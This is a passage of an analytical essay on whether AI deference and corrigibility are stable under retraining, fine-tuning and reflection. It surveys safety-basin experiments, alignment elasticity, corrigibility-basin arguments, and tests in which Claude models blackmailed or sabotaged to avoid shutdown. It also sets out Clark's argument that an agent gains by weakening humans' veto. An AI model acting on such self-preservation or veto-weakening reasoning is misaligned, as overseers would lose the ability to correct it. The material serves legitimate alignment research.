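A system that recovers very slowly is easy to mistake for one that has switched basins. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant, after a sudden shift in social norms. In the basic version of the model, a person's values V and the assistant's model of those values, M, follow

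dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

E stands for the values that suit current conditions, and w is how fast people adapt to them. The assistant learns about its user at rate λ and pulls the user towards its slightly outdated picture of them with strength α. The authors call α "alignment strength", but in these equations it measures the assistant's influence on its user.

They measured how many steps people needed to regain 90 per cent of their previous average benefit. Recovery took much longer as α rose, especially when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. This follows from the equations. With the default values λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the slowest part of a disturbance takes 20 steps to shrink to 37 per cent of its size when α is 0, 46 steps when α is 0.1, and 128 steps when α is 0.5. If the assistant learns faster, with λ = 0.5, the last figure drops to 41.

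In one simulation, a large shock hit at step 30 of 150. People with α = 0.1 recovered, while Tomašev and colleagues describe those with α = 0.5 as trapped. But the researchers also prove that the basic model always returns to its single resting point when conditions stay constant. If we ignore noise and further change, we calculate that about 37 per cent of the displacement remains at the end of the run for α = 0.5, compared with 6 per cent for α = 0.1. The strongly influenced group (α = 0.5) is therefore still recovering when the simulation stops. In the review game, by contrast, deference does not return after an easy period of 125 units, however long we wait.

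These simulations concern values, not deference, and they assume that people ought to adapt to the new conditions. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an anchor to older values could protect people when the change is harmful. An AI that adapted slowly would offer similar protection during an easy period, because it would still be deferring when the reviewers returned.

### Slowing recovery as a warning

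Small disturbances often take longer to fade when an equilibrium is about to disappear, so slower recovery might serve as a warning. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reviews this idea, known as *critical slowing down*. Slower recovery makes a system's fluctuations larger and each measurement more similar to the previous one.

The review game behaves this way if L falls gradually. Near full deference, reviewers' lapses die out at the rate L − r. A lapse shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in 2 units of time when L is 0.8, 10 units when L is 0.4, and 100 units when L is 0.31. An organisation that caused occasional small lapses and timed the recovery would notice it slowing, as a warning, before deference stopped being an equilibrium at L = 0.3.

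A warning based on slowing recovery would have to measure the right party's recovery. The AI's lapses die out at the rate L − d, which is still 0.2 when L reaches 0.3, so tests of the AI alone would show a healthy recovery at the moment the equilibrium disappeared. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* lists among the method's requirements that the slowing be visible in whatever is being measured. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) finds a related problem in linked systems, where one system's tipping can set off another's: a warning is sometimes possible for the first system but not for the second. In the review game, human checking fails first and the AI's deference follows.

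Slowing recovery gives no warning of an abrupt change in conditions or a single large shock. If L drops from 0.8 to 0.2 overnight, every earlier measurement shows reviewers recovering at the full rate of 0.5. Even when conditions change gradually, the warning may come too late. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that it may not appear until the system is very close to the threshold, by which time random fluctuations may already have tipped the system. In a field study of honey bees, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found no usable warning before colonies collapsed.

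False alarms are also possible. According to the ecological review, changes in outside noise can make fluctuations larger and more persistent even when no threshold is nearby. Reviewers' lapses could produce the same pattern if they cluster around deadlines.

A high rate of deference cannot replace these measurements. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about public trust in AI: a high-trust equilibrium can lie close to the boundary of stability, while a low-trust one can be very stable. In the review game, deference can be full at both L = 0.8 and L = 0.31, so the deference rate does not distinguish the two cases. An organisation that can estimate L directly, for example by having experts audit a random sample of proposals, does not have to wait for recovery to slow. Before it moves the AI to easier work, it can compare L with the cost of review and decide how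 much checking to keep.

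## Retraining and the stability of deference in a model's weights

In the review game, the AI responds directly to its payoffs, whereas a deployed model usually changes only when its developer retrains it. The training data is often influenced by the model itself, as when reviewers who have grown used to its behaviour rate its outputs. Retraining can correct a lapse in deference or amplify it. The outcome depends partly on the model's weights, because two models that behave alike may respond differently to the same training.

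### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. Retraining then picks the parameters that best fit the data produced under the previous version:

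θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model. In terms of learning dynamics, such a model is a rest point but not necessarily an attractor. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point if

ε < γ/β

The three quantities are:

- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. When the parameters move by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance. The distance between distributions is the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one into the other.
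- *Strong convexity*, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards in any direction. If γ is positive, the data always single out one best model.
- *Joint smoothness*, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

Retraining any two models multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the distance shrinks with each retraining, and all starting points lead to the same model.

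To see how this works in oversight, suppose a developer trains a model's bypass rate θ, the share of actions it takes without asking, to match the share z of bypasses among recently approved examples. With the loss ½(z − θ)², both γ and β are 1, and retraining simply sets θ equal to z. Suppose also that reviewers approve more bypassing when they see more of it:

z = 0.04 + ε(θ − 0.04), limited to values between 0 and 1

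A bypass rate of 4 per cent is performatively stable whatever ε is, so retraining a model at exactly that rate leaves the rate unchanged. If ε is 0.5 and a lapse raises the rate to 10 per cent, three rounds of retraining bring it down to 7, 5.5 and 4.75 per cent. If ε is 1.5, retraining after the same lapse raises the rate to 13, 17.5 and about 24 per cent, and by the seventh round the model always bypasses review, while a model that starts at 3 per cent reaches zero in four rounds. When ε is 1.5, the 4 per cent rate is therefore a separatrix between starting rates that lead to full deference and those that lead to full bypass.

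Retraining can fail to settle if the data change abruptly in response to the deployed model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the value that best fits the data is 1 whenever the deployed θ is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Reviewers would produce this pattern if they approved every bypass while bypassing was rare and rejected every one once it became common. The feedback loop is similar to the one in the inspection game, except that each retraining moves the model from one extreme to the other.

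Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good result. If the 0.04 in the example were 0.6, retraining with ε = 0.5 would settle just as reliably on a model that bypasses review 60 per cent of the time. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a more extreme case, in which the only stable model is the worst possible one when each model is measured on the data it produces. Retraining still converges to it when ε is between half the threshold and the threshold. This can happen because retraining compares candidate models on data already collected and ignores how a different model would change the data.

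### Why the theorem does not cover large neural networks

Large neural networks don't have strongly convex losses. A strongly convex loss has at most one minimum, but swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, gives a network with different weights and identical behaviour, so the best weights are not unique. Therefore no positive γ exists, and the theorem gives no threshold for ε.

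This gap matters even when deploying the model changes the data only slightly. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a convex but not strongly convex loss, in which retraining jumps between 1 and −1 however small the data's sensitivity to the model, ε, is, as long as it is positive. The example shows that retraining can fail, but not that it will fail for a language model. Developers also rarely train to the exact minimum, and smaller updates can prevent some of these jumps.

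The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This assumption fails if human overseers lose skill or become less careful, because the same model released again a year later would then get different ratings.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes several of these restrictions by letting the developer choose at random among past versions of the model. If the training algorithm is a no-regret learner, the mixture of versions becomes approximately stable. This holds no matter how the data respond, and an extension covers responses that depend on the history of deployed models. But the guarantee applies only to the mixture, so individual versions can still behave badly. The convergence rates it lists are for convex losses, so the problem with neural networks remains.

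A single stable model can be hard to find even when it exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no fast method is known. This holds just past the threshold, even with a squared loss and data that respond linearly to the model.

Developers can, however, counteract drift by adding a penalty to the loss. For convex losses, Perdomo and colleagues suggest a quadratic penalty, which makes the loss strongly convex. In the unstable bypass example, adding ½(θ − 0.04)² to the loss makes each retraining multiply the distance from 4 per cent by 0.75 instead of 1.5, so lapses die out. Dable-Heath and colleagues similarly propose limiting how far agents move from their initial configuration. In a neural network, a similar penalty could pull the weights towards an approved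 model, but it would have to outweigh any downward curvature in the loss, and it would also preserve the approved model's faults.

### How far the weights can move before refusals fail

No theorem covers neural networks, so researchers have altered models' weights and measured what happens. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) shifted the weights of four open-weight chat models, each with seven to eight billion parameters, in random directions. They gave the altered models 80 harmful requests and counted a request as a successful attack if the response contained no standard refusal phrase.

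The models kept refusing about as reliably as before until the change to their weights reached a certain size, and then refusals collapsed almost at once. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics declined gradually from the start. The altered models still wrote fluently after they stopped refusing, so the collapse was not just a general breakdown. Peng and colleagues called the range of changes over which refusals held steady a *safety basin*.

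Fine-tuning on very little data can move a model out of this safe region. Training Llama 2 on ten harmful examples raised its attack success rate on a set of 520 requests from 0.2 to 85 per cent, and training it on 100 examples raised the rate to 95 per cent. Peng and colleagues saved the weights after each pass through the data and found that every pass took the model further from its starting point, until it left the safe region.

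With 100 safe examples mixed in with the 100 harmful ones, the attack success rate stayed at 0.2 per cent. The safe examples added training pressure in the opposite direction, much as continued competent review does in the review game. The experiment doesn't show that the model would return towards its original weights without that pressure.

The size of the safe region depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, as well as on the weights. Peng and colleagues score the region from 0 to 100 by averaging a model's safety over many random changes to its weights. Removing the default system prompt lowered one Mistral model's score from 74 to 21. An organisation that measured the region under one prompt could therefore overestimate its margin under another.

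Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compare moving a model's weights in random directions with moving them in the worst direction they could find by optimisation. For Qwen2.5-7B, they show with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of random directions leave safety scores unchanged when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. But a shift of the same length in the worst direction found destroys the model's safety and its other abilities.

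They also derive a guarantee that covers every direction. If a model with random noise of standard deviation σ in its weights gives safe responses with probability p, then after fine-tuning moves the weights by a total distance s, the noisy model is safe with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For Qwen2.5-7B they find that p is at least 0.9 when σ is 0.003. With p = 0.9, the formula guarantees safe responses at least half the time only if s is below 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.004.

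The guarantee covers only a tiny distance. The model tolerates random noise of 0.003 in each of its seven billion weights, which is a change with a total length of about 250. The first step of Adam, a standard training method, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, so at a typical rate of 0.00002 it moves the full set of weights by about 1.7. A single step of ordinary full fine-tuning can therefore move the weights beyond the guaranteed distance, even though the model tolerates random changes more than a hundred times as long.

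Real fine-tuning falls between the random and worst cases. Chen and colleagues found that the change between Qwen2.5-7B and an official later version behaved much like a random direction. The model could move less far in the direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions unlike the original training data, before safety declined. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly removed the safety behaviour but left mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact. A developer who tests only an updated model's capabilities could therefore miss a loss of safety.

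### Attempts to widen the safe region or restore refusals

Chen and colleagues tried to make models more tolerant of changes to their weights by adding random noise to the weights during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. A GPT-2 model trained this way lost less performance when they later added noise or fine-tuned it. The experiment is weak evidence about safety in large models because it measured general abilities and the model had only 127 million parameters.

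Another approach restricts the direction of fine-tuning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version to get an alignment direction. They found that models stay safe when their weights move far along this direction, but only when they move a little in the direction of harmful fine-tuning, which is almost perpendicular to it. Their method penalises the part of each update perpendicular to the alignment direction.

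They tested it by fine-tuning Llama 2 on 1,000 examples, of which up to 20 per cent were harmful. Averaged over the proportions of harmful examples tested, unsafe responses fell from 21.5 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning to 4.1 per cent, with similar task accuracy. With 20 per cent harmful examples, they fell from 46.8 to 6 per cent.

This result is better evidence that the method works than that the explanation for it is correct. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, yet the earlier experiments found that models tolerate movement in most random directions well. The dangerous directions must therefore be a small subset of the perpendicular ones. The penalty opposes movement away from the aligned model only while the developer includes it in training.

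Developers can also choose fine-tuning data that disturb the model less. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two models on different fifths of a harmless instruction dataset. They ranked the examples by gradient size, a measure of how strongly each one would change the model:

| Examples used | Attack success, Qwen2.5-7B | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
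|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Moderate gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random selection | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

Even the moderate examples weakened refusals somewhat. If a developer retrains often, these small losses could add up, so testing each update against the original model would be more informative than testing it only against the previous version.

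A further update to the weights can also restore safety behaviour that fine-tuning has weakened. In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) apply one that makes harmful responses less likely while limiting the loss of performance on the task the model has just learned. After harmless fine-tuning and this repair, the rate of harmful responses was 3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 8.1 and 3.4 per cent for the best competing methods.

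They argue that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights rather than erasing it. Their evidence is that a model's losses on different harmful texts before fine-tuning correlate strongly with its losses afterward (0.77 to 0.995 across six models). But correlation ignores the overall level of loss, so it would still be perfect if every harmful response became easier to produce by the same amount. The successful repair is better evidence that the behaviour is recoverable, although someone has to notice the problem and apply the update.

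All these experiments map or enlarge tolerance regions. To establish a basin of attraction, researchers would have to displace a model, continue some ordinary training process, and show that the model returned. Measuring a model immediately after altering it cannot show this. The repairs and penalties show that developers can push a model back, but not that it would return without their help.

### Elasticity and the pull towards pretraining

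In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a restoring force that pulls aligned models away from their safety training and back toward the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They call this tendency *elasticity*. They compare the pretraining and alignment datasets to two springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring. A disturbance stretches the weaker spring more, so the model loses more of what it learned from the smaller alignment dataset.

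Their theorem treats a language model as a data compressor and considers one trained on a large dataset, a small one, and an even smaller one that disturbs its fit to the first two. As the third dataset grows, the model's fit to the small dataset worsens faster than its fit to the large one, roughly in proportion to the ratio of their sizes. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as alignment, the alignment behaviour would degrade about a thousand times as fast as the pretrained behaviour.

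The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together. In practice, developers usually fine-tune a model without the pretraining data, which then affects the model only through what remains in the weights. Ji and colleagues also assume a particular statistical distribution for the data and acknowledge this as a limitation.

Their first experiment tests *resistance*, the idea that models are easier to train backwards than forwards. The researchers fine-tuned a model in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on the responses of later ones (forwards) and later copies on the responses of earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. Some differences were large, such as 0.159 against 0.202, while the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721.

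A lower loss does not necessarily mean the model is being pulled back. The two directions use different training texts, and if the earlier copy's responses are more predictable, any model will reach a lower loss on them.

The second experiment tests *rebound*. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe responses, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but their safety scores fell faster and ended lower than those of models that had seen fewer. The decline then slowed. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

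Part of this pattern can be explained without a restoring force. The safer a model is, the more an unsafe example differs from what it would have written, so the first updates are larger. But larger updates alone do not explain why the safer models ended up less safe than the others. If safety were a single quantity that gradually moved towards the same target in every model, a model that started safer could fall to the level of the others but not below it. The extra safe training must have changed something else that made the models more vulnerable, and elasticity is one possible explanation.

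None of these experiments shows models reverting without training that drives them back. Ji and colleagues trained them on unsafe or negative examples, or on responses from an earlier copy. A model's weights stay where they are when training stops, unlike a stretched spring, which returns when released. A closer test of spring-like behaviour would be to continue training on neutral data and check whether the model moved towards its pretrained behaviour.

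The 2026 study by Bach and colleagues comes closer to this, because its fine-tuning data were harmless. Models trained on the examples with the largest gradients ended up closer to the pretrained model's behaviour, and further from the aligned model's, than models trained on examples with moderate gradients. Qwen2.5-7B ended up at a distance of 0.14 from the pretrained model and 0.25 from the aligned model after training on the largest-gradient examples, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 after training on the moderate ones.

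Answer length could explain some of this movement more simply. Bach and colleagues report that many of the large-gradient examples required short answers, while the aligned models preferred long ones. Learning to answer briefly could bring a model's output closer to the pretrained model's even without a general tendency to move that way. The researchers also compared the gradients with the direction from aligned to pretrained weights, and found modest correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 in parts of the final layer and none in the middle layers. They call these results preliminary.

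The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the spring analogy suggests. Alignment behaviour is often easier to lose than to build, and some training on harmless data makes models more like their pretrained versions. A general restoring force toward pretrained behaviour, if one exists, would make deference less stable unless pretraining had already favoured it.

Tolerance and restoring force may not increase together as models get larger. Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both report that larger models tolerate more random change, but Ji and colleagues find that larger models lose safety faster at first when trained on opposing data.

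### Refusal is not the same as deference

Most of these studies measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, but a model can refuse to help build a weapon and still resist its own replacement. A model whose refusals survived every attempt by its developer to change them would even violate corrigibility's requirement to accept modification, and the developer could not correct mistaken refusals.

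The *resistance* that Ji and colleagues describe is also different from a model trying to prevent its own retraining. They measured how easily training changed the weights, and their experiments gave models no opportunity to evade training. A model might be easy to retrain and still try to avoid retraining when it gets the chance.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give more direct evidence about behaviour towards overseers. They tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional situations that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In some scenarios, the model could avoid being shut down by using blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of trials, averaged over the three tests.

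Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the training responses also explained the values behind the decision, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. They achieved the same improvement with far less data by training instead on examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice.

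Training on the advice examples reduced misbehaviour in separate automated audits, but training on close copies of the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also trained on scenarios like the test, almost never chose blackmail but still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. A model can therefore appear safe again after retraining when it has only learned the cases the evaluator used.

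Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures came from gaps in safety training. Most of that training consisted of conversations, so it taught the model little about acting as an agent with tools, and the model fell back on expectations from pretraining when it had to act as one. One piece of supporting evidence is that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories did not involve similar situations.

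This explanation resembles elasticity but does not require the weights to move back. The same weights can produce deference in familiar situations and pretrained habits in unfamiliar ones. If so, preventing the weights from drifting would not fix the problem, because the model never learned to defer in unfamiliar situations.

### Does deference survive further training?

Two developers report different results on whether this kind of alignment training lasts. Kutasov and colleagues found that its benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning and that alignment kept improving during it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that the effects mostly faded. OpenAI took a model similar in size to its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, another on the same number about AIs behaving badly, and a third on neither.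 It then gave all three the same training in reasoning, mathematics and coding, without any safety training.

On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on good behaviour scored best and the copy trained on bad behaviour scored worst. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, the differences were mostly small or inconsistent. Blackmail was an exception. The copy trained on good behaviour did better than the one trained on bad behaviour, and both did better than the third copy. Blackmail was also the only conversational test on which scores did not improve during reinforcement learning.

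The two studies used different documents, models and later training, so they do not directly contradict each other. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Anthropic's production models also receive alignment examples and rewards in later stages, which may help preserve that effect.

OpenAI's comparison has part of the design needed to test for an attractor, because models with different histories then received the same training. Similar final results could mean that this training drew the models towards the same behaviour. But the documents may never have had much effect on behaviour in the realistic tests, leaving little difference for later training to remove. Even if there is an attractor, it might be a mixture of good and bad behaviour determined by the reasoning tasks, rather than reliable deference.

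One of OpenAI's tests measures *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly much more broadly. Scores on this test improved during reinforcement learning in all three copies. But OpenAI had not first induced the problem through narrow training, so the result does not show that further training can reverse it.

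To test the stability of deference directly, researchers could take a model that reliably accepts correction and fine-tune copies until they resisted it in different shares of trials, say 5, 20 and 50 per cent. They would then give every copy the same further training, with no examples about correction or shutdown, and measure deference in situations that none of the training had covered. If only the copies with lower resistance rates recovered, this would be evidence of a basin of attraction and would give a rough estimate of its boundary. If each copy stayed about where it started, the original model would have only a tolerance region. The researchers would need to repeat the test with other kinds of training, because a model could recover when trained on coding tasks but drift further when trained on ratings from careless reviewers.

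## The claim that nearly corrigible AI becomes more corrigible

In the retraining experiments, any correction back towards safe behaviour had to come from developers. In Paul Christiano's argument for a basin of attraction, the correction comes partly from the AI, because a nearly corrigible system helps people find and repair its remaining faults.

### Christiano's argument

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses the word broadly. A corrigible AI helps people to check whether they built the right system, correct its mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and keep control of their resources. Christiano has in mind an *act-based* agent, which tries to satisfy its overseer's short-term preferences. The argument runs as follows:

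1. Agents generally prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If an agent has a distorted copy of its overseer's preferences, its successors will probably inherit the distortion and may add to it.
2. The overseer also has preferences about the agent itself, for example that it should be honest and shut down when told to.
3. An agent that knows the overseer's preferences only approximately can still know that the overseer would want the approximation to improve.
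4. The agent therefore helps to improve it, and builds successors that share the overseer's preferences instead of its own distorted version.
5. So a whole neighbourhood of imperfect designs leads to the same place, and developers only have to get close enough.

The argument depends most on step 3, which requires that people's wish to correct an AI be much easier to learn than the rest of their values. Christiano thinks it is. Predicting that people would object to being misled seems easier than working out how to mislead them, and more capable agents should predict better.

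In the off-switch game, an AI waits for the human because the human's decision gives it useful information. Christiano's agent shuts down because the overseer prefers it to, so its deference shouldn't weaken when harmful proposals become rare or when it has little left to learn. Christiano expects much less from an AI that shares people's long-term values and defers only to further those values, because a slight difference in values would turn it into an adversary.

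Christiano compares a corrigible AI to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, in an argument he calls "not at all formal". Some small changes to a mind would still make it lose corrigibility, so developers have to choose designs whose likely successors stay corrigible. A learned form of corrigibility could also fail in unfamiliar situations, and would not by itself protect against such failures.

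### Corrigibility as the only goal

In *0. CAST*, Max Harms (2024) proposes "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST), which means training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal. Most other goals give an AI a reason to protect itself from modification, because a modified AI might stop pursuing them. Harms argues that corrigibility is almost the only useful goal that doesn't create this reason. An almost-corrigible AI should therefore help its developers when they try to make it more corrigible.

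Harms doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge automatically from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences, as Christiano's approach would require. The two arguments also locate the restoring force in different places:

| | Christiano | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| State | How closely the AI's preferences match the overseer's | How close the AI is to having corrigibility as its only goal |
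| Dynamics | The AI improves itself and builds successors | Developers modify the AI, with its help |
| Restoring force | The AI acts on the overseer's wish for a better match | Developers repair faults, and the AI does not resist |
| Opposing force | Errors large enough to disrupt corrigibility itself | A tendency to learn to be less corrigible |

Harms says corrigibility may be "anti-natural", meaning that capable agents may tend to lose it as they learn, and leaves open whether this tendency would outweigh the pull toward corrigibility. In Harms's version of the claim, that pull is limited by how well developers can see what needs repair, so it would weaken if overseers lost skill.

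An illustrative calculation shows what either version needs. Let e be the share of an AI's dispositions that are faulty. In each round of development, people and the AI together repair a fraction 0.5(1 − e) of the faults, since a faultier AI is less help, and the redesign adds new faults equal to 0.08:

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + 0.08 − 0.5eₜ(1 − eₜ)

The share of faulty dispositions has a stable rest point at 0.2, whose basin of attraction ends at a second rest point, 0.8. An AI that starts with 70 per cent of its dispositions faulty improves until 20 per cent are faulty, and one that starts at 10 per cent gets worse until it reaches the same level. If each redesign adds more than 0.125 to the faulty share, there is no rest point and faults accumulate from any start. An attractor at full corrigibility therefore requires repairs to outpace new faults even when few faults remain, in addition to willing help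 from the AI.

### Whether a corrigible system resists drift

In 2020, the AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Rohin Shah debated the basin argument online, and another participant pointed out that it combines two claims. One is that a corrigible AI will notice and correct any drift away from corrigibility, which would make corrigibility asymptotically stable. The other is that a partly corrigible AI will help people make it fully corrigible, which would make the basin large.

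Byrnes doubted even the claim about drift. An AI can change in a vast number of ways as it learns, and corrigibility is an attractor only if something pulls the AI back from all of them. Suppose there are a million independent directions of change, each with a 99.9999 per cent chance of being self-correcting. The chance that all of them are self-correcting is only 37 per cent. If the chance for each direction is 99.999 per cent instead, the overall chance falls to about 1 in 22,000.

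Shah replied that the directions need not be independent, because one mechanism could cover them all. An intelligent AI that wants to stay corrigible avoids changes that would make it less so. The same counting argument would imply that no AI could stay dangerous. Another participant noted that the ground around a valley floor has to rise in infinitely many directions, yet valleys are common because the same geology shapes all the slopes. Training also changes an AI in relatively few directions, since most possible changes would make it worse at everything and training avoids them.

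This reply refutes the simple multiplication argument, but a few directions are enough to cause problems if training keeps pushing the model along a bad one. Harmful fine-tuning weakened models' refusals in this way.

Byrnes's second objection, which does not depend on counting, is that an AI can't know how a new idea will affect its goals until it has had the idea. In his example, a corrigible AI studies its supervisor and realises how much she loves her best friend. Since it tends to adopt her attitudes, it starts to care about the friend too. It resolves to help the supervisor with everything unless she someday tries to hurt the friend. The exception will probably never matter, but the AI is no longer corrigible, and it has a reason to keep the exception.

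Shah answered that any goal can drift in this way, and that intelligent agents get better at keeping their goals stable. A toddler surrounded by buttons that scramble its brain is in trouble, but an adult who knows what the buttons do can avoid them. Byrnes responded that an AI might become dangerous before it becomes good at preserving its goals. Making AI more capable brings both moments closer and does not obviously change which comes first.

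Byrnes suggested keeping an earlier version of the AI, running it occasionally and letting it reverse changes it judged harmful. This would provide a restoring force from outside the current AI, provided the earlier version could understand its successor.

### Experiments on reflection

The property that Byrnes doubts is a form of *reflective stability*. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen and colleagues (2024) call a property of an AI reflectively stable if the AI would keep it when given the choice to modify itself. They describe how language models might lose an unstable form of alignment as the models get better at long tasks.

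An agent working on a long task has plans at several levels, from general aims to immediate steps. A good planner abandons a strategy when rethinking it would lead to a different choice. If the agent does this at every level, it will also reconsider its most general commitments, and it might stop deferring. The danger therefore arises only if the model reconsiders its plans whenever doing so would change its priorities, and would revise its high-level preferences if it examined them.

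Lucassen and colleagues tested for both tendencies. To study stepping back, they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 quadratic equations that don't factor neatly and told them to try factoring first. They compared when a model switched to the quadratic formula with when it would have chosen to switch if interrupted and asked. To study preference instability, they used preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. They found that both tendencies increased with scale and capability.

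This trend is a mild problem for Shah's view that goals become more stable as agents become more intelligent. But the preference test covered only two models, both now several generations old, and Lucassen and colleagues describe their evaluations as preliminary. The tests also did not let models modify themselves or examine whether they would abandon deference after reflection.

### Whether a partly corrigible system moves closer

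Shah's main intuition about the size of the basin was that an intelligent agent with a 95 per cent correct definition of corrigibility would help people reach 100 per cent. Byrnes replied with the example of an AI that always does what its supervisor wants, unless this would drive Amazonian frogs to extinction. The exception would almost never come up, so the AI might seem more than 99.9 per cent corrigible. But it would resist any attempt to remove the exception, because its successor might then let the frogs die out. Byrnes accepted that Shah's claim would hold under some definition of "95 per cent corrigible", and thought finding one would be very useful.

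Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, gives a more general reason for an AI to resist. The paper considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected about the goal or how it pursues it. Human oversight is purely a risk to such an agent. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if left alone and nothing if people intervene. A 5 per cent chance of intervention lowers its expected total by 5 units, and reducing that chance to 1 per cent recovers 4 of them. This holds for almost any goal.

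An agent that cares about human welfare still has this incentive. It would not destroy humanity, but it could make people less likely to use their veto, for instance by influencing the few who hold it. If it adds up welfare across the whole population, harm to those few counts for little. Under Clark's simplifying assumptions, the harm deters the agent only if the share of the population holding the veto is at least as large as the share of its goal that the agent would recover. If the agent would recover 1 per cent, at least 80 million people out of 8 billion would have to hold the veto.

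Clark presents this as an incentive, not a prediction. The agent may have no worthwhile way to weaken the veto, and researchers disagree about whether real AI systems treat their goals as settled. An agent uncertain of its goal may prefer to keep the veto, as in the off-switch game. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that values people's ability to correct it as an end in itself, which is what Harms proposes to build.

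Near misses are a different matter. Suppose an AI gives weight w to keeping the human veto intact and weight 1 − w to some settled goal. Weakening the veto costs 1 unit on the first count and gains g units on the second. The AI then preserves the veto only if

w > g/(1 + g)

The weight on the veto has to exceed 90 per cent if g is 9, and 99 per cent if g is 99. An AI with a weight of 95 per cent would therefore cooperate with its own correction when g is 9 but resist once it became capable enough for g to reach 99, even though its preferences had not changed. In this model, greater capability shrinks the basin. The calculation assumes that the AI trades the two aims off against each other, so giving the veto absolute priority would avoid the problem, if developers could train that priority reliably.

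### Running out of visible faults

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen (2025) accepts that developers can test an AI, understand its failures and repair them. Gillen objects that this process will fix all the detectable problems but run out of evidence before it reaches the most serious ones.

Gillen compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. Early versions leak or handle badly when loaded, and the builders can fix these problems easily. But the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Most of the difficulty is working out how the ocean differs from the lake, such as how much stress large waves cause and how quickly salt water corrodes the parts. Builders who fix only the problems they see on the lake will not produce a ship that survives.

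The equivalent of the storm is an AI that has helped run ten large research projects, designed improvements to itself and thought hard about its own motives. These conditions could expose faults that earlier tests missed:

- The AI may have a desire that it never acts on because it has no realistic way to satisfy it, until it gains more options.
- Its good behaviour may rest on habits that it abandons once it examines them carefully.
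- It may defer only to people who know more than it does, and stop when it overtakes them.

Gillen argues that machine learning makes this worse because the easiest way to remove a bad behaviour is to train against examples of it. The behaviour disappears, but developers can't tell whether they removed the cause or only taught the model to pass the test.

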